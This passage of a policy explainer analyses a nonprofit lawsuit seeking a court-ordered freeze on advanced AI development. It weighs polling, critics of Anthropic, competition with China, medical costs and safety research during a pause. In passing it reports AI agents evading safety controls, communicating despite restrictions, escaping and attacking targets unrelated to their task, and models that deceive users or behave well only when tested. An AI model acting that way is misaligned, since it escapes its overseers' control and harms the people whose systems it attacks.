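The fullest collection of polls is Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn't Buying It*, which compiles other organisations' polling. Some of the polls come from established pollsters and research bodies such as Gallup, Pew, Ipsos and Quinnipiac, and others from organisations that campaign on AI.

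The poll closest to the headline is by the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. In October 2025 it found that 64 percent of adults wanted an "immediate pause" on developing advanced AI until the technology was proven safe. "Immediately" is therefore fair, but "huge" is too strong for 64 percent. "AI stopped" omits that the pause would apply only to advanced AI and would end once the technology was proven safe.

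Another question in the same survey, about "expert-level" AI, shows how much the second qualification matters. Of all respondents, 57 percent opposed developing such AI under current conditions. Most of these opponents, 40 percent of respondents, wanted a halt until it was proven controllable and safe, while the other 17 percent said that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent of respondents wanted AI developed as quickly as possible, which is evidence against the claim that the public supports a race.

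The lawsuit matches the poll more closely than the headline does, because the lawsuit would leave today's chatbots on sale. A judge or legislator who takes the headline literally would think the plaintiffs' request is more extreme than it is.

The headline fits a pattern in how Public Citizen describes polls. In April 2026, its *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* claimed that voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". Its *Americans Want an Aggressive Crackdown on AI* describes support for a "draconian crackdown" and says voters have "unanimously" rejected self-regulation. The rejection was not unanimous in the survey Public Citizen lists on self-regulation, in which 82 percent of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves.

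Some of the listed polls suggest that the public probably does not want AI in general abolished. In a Fox News poll of December 2025, 80 percent favoured a careful approach to developing AI, which implies that development would continue. In March 2026, Ipsos found that 66 percent wanted AI development to slow down and that 76 percent felt people needed to keep up with its progress. Pew's 2026 survey, as summarised by The Washington Stand, found that only 16 percent expected AI to be good for society, but nearly half of adults used chatbots.

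Public Citizen is right that the public distrusts AI companies and wants more regulation. Independent surveys by AP-NORC and Annenberg found the same. Both organisations also found that people want AI to be developed more slowly and kept under control, but neither asked whether development should stop.

### How the question changes the answer

A 2025 Gallup survey, which Public Citizen also cites, shows what happens when a question mentions a cost. Gallup ran it with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the US to stay ahead in technology. Two of its results work as a pair:

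- 97 percent agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules and regulations.
- 80 percent wanted the government to keep its safety and data-security rules "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly".

Out of every 100 adults, 97 support rules for AI in principle, and 80 support them even if they slow progress. So at least 17 of the 97, or about one in six, do not say they support rules that slow progress. Some of them may oppose slower progress, and others may be unsure. The questions also differ in other ways, so the mention of speed may not explain the whole drop.

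Another poll shows a larger gap. Demand Progress' *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) reports that 79 percent of voters wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, but only 57 percent wanted more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress". Demand Progress campaigns for such oversight, so it had no obvious reason to understate the second figure. Part of the gap may come from people who want AI to be safe but dislike government.

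Slower progress is also a mild drawback compared with what a freeze might involve. Support would probably fall further if a pollster mentioned delayed medical treatments or losses in retirement accounts, and would probably rise if the pollster mentioned that AI agents had broken into a government health database. Both considerations are relevant, so there may be no neutral way to ask the question in one sentence.

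The effect of mentioning China is harder to assess, because pollsters have tended to ask loaded questions. In July 2024, the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between "a careful, controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. But the institute described that approach as one that kept dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so people who worried about China also had a reason to choose it.

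Blue Rose Research asked people to choose between help for workers who lose their jobs to AI and incentives for companies to outcompete the rest of the world. Nearly 60 percent chose help for workers, according to Gizmodo. But Blue Rose also told respondents that the incentives might let companies profit "while eliminating jobs in the US", which makes the second option unappealing.

The AP-NORC survey used plainer wording. Slightly less than half of adults rated competing with China as extremely or very important, compared with about eight in ten for human control. This suggests that Trump's main argument against a slowdown is less persuasive to the public than he thinks. However, respondents rated each goal separately and did not have to choose between them. A better test would ask two random groups the same question about a freeze and tell only one that Chinese companies would continue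 development.

Support for regulation seems to persist despite counterarguments. In a survey by the University of Maryland (2025), many people accepted that regulation might harm innovation, but majorities of both parties still favoured five proposals before Congress to regulate AI. The same argument might weaken support for halting development more than it weakens support for regulation.

### No poll on the lawsuit

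No pollster appears to have published results on the lawsuit. AP-NORC finished its interviews more than six weeks before the nonprofits filed, so readers can only infer support for the suit from answers to other questions.

The 68 percent support for the Sanders and Casar bill is probably the best starting point for estimating support for the suit, which could be considerably lower. Some voters who would accept a pause from Congress might object to a single state judge imposing one, or to an order that left Chinese developers free to continue. Others might prefer a court because they don't trust politicians. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent said they trusted neither party to handle AI well, and 31 percent approved of Trump's handling of it.

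A useful poll would describe the order the nonprofits want, including the fact that existing models would stay available, and list both the dangers of AI and the likely drawbacks of a freeze. It would also offer milder options, such as outside inspections or a slowdown. Many people who say AI is moving too fast might prefer one of these. Until a poll gives them that choice, neither the nonprofits nor the companies can claim that the public supports their position on a freeze.

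## The arguments of safety advocates and critics over a court-ordered freeze

Much of the argument over freezing AI development is older than the lawsuit, and many of the people making it were discussing a pause in general. The nonprofits gave their reasons on 12 November, when Public Citizen announced that they wanted to freeze advanced AI "before catastrophe strikes". Within about a week, Public Citizen sent its supporters a letter that explained the reasons at greater length and asked for money. Sommer (2026), a Bluesky user, reposted it.

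The complaint relies heavily on executives' predictions of doom. In the letter, Public Citizen is more cautious on this point and tells its supporters that the case holds up even without the "most grandiose claims", because AI systems have already bypassed safeguards, entered other people's computers and helped terrorists. It adds that a halt would preserve people's ability to decide for themselves how AI shapes their future.

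Matthew Platkin, the nonprofits' lead lawyer, went further in a remark that Public Citizen included, calling it "patently illegal" for a company to build and sell anything it knows to be unsafe in any way. That is too broad, since companies lawfully sell motorcycles and kitchen knives. His argument is stronger when he adds that AI could "exterminate the human race", because it is hard to think of a benefit that would justify a large risk of extinction.

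Public Citizen wants the companies to pause their most dangerous systems "until enforceable safety standards are in place". The two requests that EconoTimes reports from the complaint have no end date. Public Citizen's condition would make a freeze a way to get Congress to act, because the companies would have a strong reason to lobby for standards so that they could resume work. But if Congress never agreed on any, a temporary order could last for years.

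People at the plaintiff organisations had been warning about AI for some time without, as far as is known, proposing a court-ordered freeze:

- In 2025 Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said of models that deceive and threaten users, "This is not science fiction", according to International Business Times' *Shifting the Narrative*. His group was then concentrating on public education.
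- In March 2026 Rick Claypool, a research director at Public Citizen, called for faster action to protect people from chatbots, according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026).
- In August Public Citizen accused AI companies of hypocrisy for warning about their own technology after years of fighting regulation, as Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* recounts.

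### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, six days after the nonprofits sued and the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a large group of academics, campaigners and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They write that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while retreating from its safety promises and pushing for rules that would benefit itself. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". They acknowledge that its rivals are in the same race, but single out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safe one.

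The complaint about weakened pledges is based on Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, which the organisers cite, according to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026). City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Anthropic defended its record in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. It claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when to slow development. Critics say Anthropic had already weakened that policy. The delay that Dario Amodei announced on 30 November answers them in part, because Anthropic did slow down alone, but the delay was voluntary and the company could decide against one next time.

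The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, led the effort, according to its newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*). The Center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says only that the Center "joined" the coalition, though it lists the Center's email addresses for enquiries. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. Anthropic's share sale nevertheless raised over $81 billion, a record. In 2023 Amodei signed a one-sentence warning about extinction that the Center had organised, so relations between the company and some safety advocates have worsened.

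The statement is separate from the lawsuit and does not mention it or call for a freeze, although two signers have links to the plaintiffs. Phil Aroneanu runs Irreplaceable, evidently the group behind the first-named plaintiff, and Sarah Gardner co-founded and formerly led Heat Initiative. The leaders of PauseAI also signed, as did Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute.

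Some other signers would probably strongly dislike a freeze. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, helped found a movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, whose business depends on a steady supply of freely available models. People who think Anthropic is too reckless could sign alongside people who think it wants to stifle competition.

David Sacks, an investor outside the safety movement who has advised Trump on AI, makes the accusation about competition. In August, Fortune (2026) reports, he accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic frightens the government into adopting rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. This objection may have merit against licensing or audits, but it hardly applies to the order the nonprofits seek, which would stop Anthropic and leave start-ups free to catch up.

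The safety organisations' general positions are clearer than their views of the suit. In its 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The nonprofits likewise want to cap development at the level of existing systems, but for five company groups and with no end date. PauseAI wants a treaty. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another signer, argued for a worldwide halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Someone with these views could welcome an American freeze as a start or consider it far too small.

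### China and other developers

The order would bind five American company groups. Chinese developers could continue their work, and so could American companies that the nonprofits did not sue, such as Microsoft and Amazon. The Trump administration cites competition with China when arguing against much milder measures.

Chinese developers are close enough for this to matter. In November 2026 their best open-weight models were some months behind the best American models. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run it. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and worked well. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later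 would take years, according to "US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen" (The Record, November 2026). Their report is good evidence that Chinese models are useful to ordinary businesses, but weaker evidence that Chinese developers could advance the frontier by themselves.

The fixed baseline makes the problem worse. Suppose a judge granted the freeze at the end of 2028, after a trial. Read literally, the order would require the companies to withdraw any system more capable than those they had in November 2026. If Chinese developers were six months behind and kept going, they would have passed that level around May 2027. Californians could then download Chinese models more capable than anything OpenAI or Google could legally sell them, and those models might well be less safe.

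Supporters of a freeze can reply that Chinese developers are close behind partly because they follow American ones. They read American research and can train their models on the answers of stronger American models, a technique called distillation. If American developers stopped, Chinese developers would lose some of this help, and they also have fewer advanced chips. A freeze would therefore probably slow Chinese progress a little, but developers who are only months behind already know most of what they need to continue.

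A deeper disagreement concerns what winning the race would achieve. If nobody can control superintelligence, it hardly matters which country builds it first, and slowing even one group of developers may gain useful time. But if somebody can control it, who wins matters enormously. Amodei wants a slowdown because he fears losing control, but he opposes stopping because he also fears an authoritarian government with obedient superintelligent AI. The nonprofits mostly argue as if loss of control were the only danger.

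An international agreement would deal with both. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to "UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year" (Al Jazeera, November 2026). He was talking about AI risks in general, and such a framework need not include a pause.

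Beijing may be more open to an agreement than American critics assume. "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" (November 2026), an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warns that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. But the essay doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything, and China and the US are still a long way from a halt that each can verify. Neither country signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, even though it set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" (The Next Web, November 2026).

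A freeze could complicate negotiations with China. The president could offer to stop American companies if China stopped its own, but a judge cannot, and an unconditional order would give China the American concession without requiring anything in return. The US government would have a stronger reason to negotiate if American companies had already stopped, but it would also have a strong reason to get Congress to overturn the order, which would probably be easier than concluding a treaty. An order that lapsed unless China accepted similar limits would avoid some of these problems, but it would involve a San Francisco judge in foreign policy.

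### Speculation about catastrophe

Writing about the suit, Hetzscholdt accepts that AI systems have evaded safety controls but calls claims about existential threats speculative. His main example of a real control problem is the Hugging Face break-in. Before the agents reached the internet, they found ways to communicate with one another despite restrictions meant to prevent it. He is right that such evidence doesn't show that AI will kill everyone.

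The State of AI, a news site, makes a similar point about AI researchers' warnings in general, calling a personal probability for an unprecedented event "a considered guess" and adding that some serious researchers put the risk near zero. It also complains that most headlines left out Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's caveat that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about future systems that could improve themselves.

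These numbers are guesses, as the critics say, but so is an estimate near zero. Nobody can measure how often superintelligence causes extinction, so waiting for such a measurement before setting policy in effect means assuming that the risk is small. People can, however, study whether the supposed steps toward disaster are happening. Models have evaded controls and sped up AI research, but as far as anyone knows, they have not resisted a determined attempt to shut them down across the internet.

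Hubinger's caveat may help the nonprofits more than it hurts them. In October METR reviewed the risk report he relied on and agreed, as its best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low. But METR thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training ("Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report", October 2026). If limited ability is most of what protects people, making models more capable removes that protection. This is a good argument for not letting capabilities advance faster than safeguards, but a judge couldn't use it to determine how likely a catastrophe is, or why the safe limit should be whatever each company had on 12 November.

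The State of AI reports Coxon's warning that, in the most aggressive scenarios, things could be out of control by the end of 2027. If that year ends without a loss of control, those scenarios will look less plausible, but a judge who has to decide on a freeze before then will not have that evidence. If the scenarios come true, there may be nobody able to enforce an order afterwards.

### Judges and technology policy

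OpenAI argued in the earlier Hawaii case that Congress and the president should decide how to regulate AI. Tamlyn Hunt, who brought that case, answered in Scientific American that he was not comfortable leaving such decisions to "this president or this Congress", which had done nothing to regulate AI. Many people will sympathise with his distrust of politicians, but it doesn't show that judges would make these decisions well.

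Apart from the legal obstacles, a trial is a poor way to weigh interests that nobody in the courtroom represents. The judge would hear from nonprofits and AI companies, but cancer patients hoping for a new drug and hospitals that fear a cyberattack would have no lawyers there. Legislators, whom voters can remove, can hear from all of these groups, fund inspectors and adjust a rule every year.

The nonprofits deny that they are asking for new policy. Public Citizen's letter quotes one of its leaders, presumably its co-president Robert Weissman, as saying that they want the court to "apply existing law" and find the companies' practices unlawful. This argument is convincing for agents that break into computers, because legislators outlawed that long ago. It is much less convincing for a limit on AI capabilities. Existing law hardly helps a judge choose a limit, so the judge would be making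 policy.

Still, courts have sometimes restrained an industry before Congress did. In 1998 the big American cigarette companies settled lawsuits by 46 states and accepted limits on their advertising. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration broad power over tobacco until 2009. But the states could cite decades of deaths, and the companies kept selling cigarettes. The example better supports using lawsuits to win restrictions and compensation than using one to halt an industry's research.

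### Delayed medicines and discoveries

In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. If he is right, each year with such AI would bring roughly a decade of ordinary progress, and a long freeze would lead to many deaths that faster medical progress could have prevented. He was writing about AI in general, two years before the suit, and he runs a company that sells AI.

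The order would still allow some medical AI. Doctors and scientists could keep using every existing model, and companies could probably build specialised tools that are less capable overall than their best system. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, cannot write software or hack a computer, so an improved version should fall below the ceiling. But a judge might have to rule on whether it does, because AlphaFold is far better than Google's chatbot at predicting protein shapes. The order would, however, prevent companies from building the general-purpose AI scientist that Amodei had in mind.

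The nonprofits' best answer is that a delay postpones these benefits, while extinction would lose them for good. This is true, but people who die during the delay never get the benefits. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so if a one-year freeze delayed a complete cure by a year, about 10 million people would die who could have been saved. That assumption is generous to the critics. With about 8 billion people alive, the freeze would still save more lives on average if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about an eighth of a percentage point.

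That looks like a low bar to anyone who shares Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go really badly, but a freeze wouldn't necessarily remove much of that risk. The reduction could be close to zero if other developers reached the same dangerous systems a few months later, or well above an eighth of a point if companies used the year to solve an important safety problem. The medical objection therefore depends largely on what China does and on whether safety research would advance during a freeze.

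### Safety research during a freeze

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire" (2023) that a pause would cut researchers off from their main source of evidence about safety, because they learn to make AI safe largely by building each new generation of models and seeing what goes wrong. She was responding to general proposals for a pause, three years before this suit. She also warned that chips and methods would keep improving during a pause, so developers could make a sudden jump in capability when it ended instead of a series of small steps that people could learn from.

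The first part of this argument was stronger in 2023, when models were, in Amodei's view, still too weak to show the relevant problems. Under a freeze, researchers could keep experimenting on today's models for as long as they liked. For example, they could study why the July agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and whether a particular kind of training prevents it. There seems to be plenty of such work to do.

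However, some problems may appear only in stronger models. A model that recognises tests more reliably might behave well in every test and badly elsewhere, and researchers cannot fully study that behaviour in a model incapable of it. A freeze would be useful until researchers had learned what they could from existing systems, and after that it would mostly delay further learning. Nobody knows whether that will take six months or ten years. An exception for small, isolated experiments with stronger models would help, but it would also let companies keep building the models the nonprofits want to stop.

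The worry about a sudden jump is stronger if the order ends abruptly, for instance because an appeals court reverses it. OpenAI or Google could spend the years of the freeze buying chips and planning, then train a much larger model as soon as it ends. A judge could reduce this risk by lifting the limit in stages. The order might also have to cover these preparations, which would make it even harder to supervise.

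With no new frontier models to build, the companies would have many skilled people and much computing power available for safety work. But they would also have less revenue growth to pay for it, and some researchers would leave for developers that were still building frontier models. Public Citizen's condition that companies meet a safety standard before resuming would help by giving them a commercial reason to fund the research.

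### What the suit could achieve if it fails

If the lawsuit survives an early motion to dismiss, the nonprofits can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, even if they later lose their bid for a freeze. They would presumably ask what the companies knew about their agents' escapes, how staff rated the danger, and whether managers overruled them. Minnesota's lawsuit against the tobacco industry in the 1990s made millions of pages of internal documents public, and researchers still use them.

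The companies would ask the judge to keep much of the material confidential, and they would have a reasonable case for hiding details that could help hackers or competitors. Florida and the eight other states can also demand documents from OpenAI, and congressional committees can do the same from January. The nonprofits' suit would reveal the most new information about Google, Meta and SpaceX, because outsiders know much less about their safety failures.

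The suit could also put pressure on Congress. Axios' *AI safety goes to court* (2026) suggested in March that lawsuits over chatbots and violence might push Congress to set federal standards before states or judges did. The same reasoning applies to a freeze, perhaps more strongly, because even a small chance of a court order could make companies prefer a moderate law. Hetzscholdt thinks that whoever wins, the case strengthens the argument for mandatory independent audits and stricter controls on agents. If that is the suit's main effect, asking for a freeze may have helped partly by making those proposals look mild.

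But losing could do harm, because the companies could tell legislators that a court had examined the danger and found it too speculative, even if the judge had dismissed the case over a narrow issue such as the nonprofits' staff hours. An early defeat before a trial judge would do limited legal damage, since the ruling would not bind other California judges. A published appeals court decision would bind trial judges throughout the state, and might block a later suit by someone with a better claim, such as a company that an AI agent had hacked.

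The consequences of a defeat would also depend on the court's reasoning. If an appeals court held that the UCL does not cover AI development, California's legislators could amend the law the following year. But neither they nor Congress could pass a law to override a ruling that the First Amendment protects a company's right to build more capable models. The nonprofits would then have made it harder to pass the safety standards they say they want the companies to wait for.
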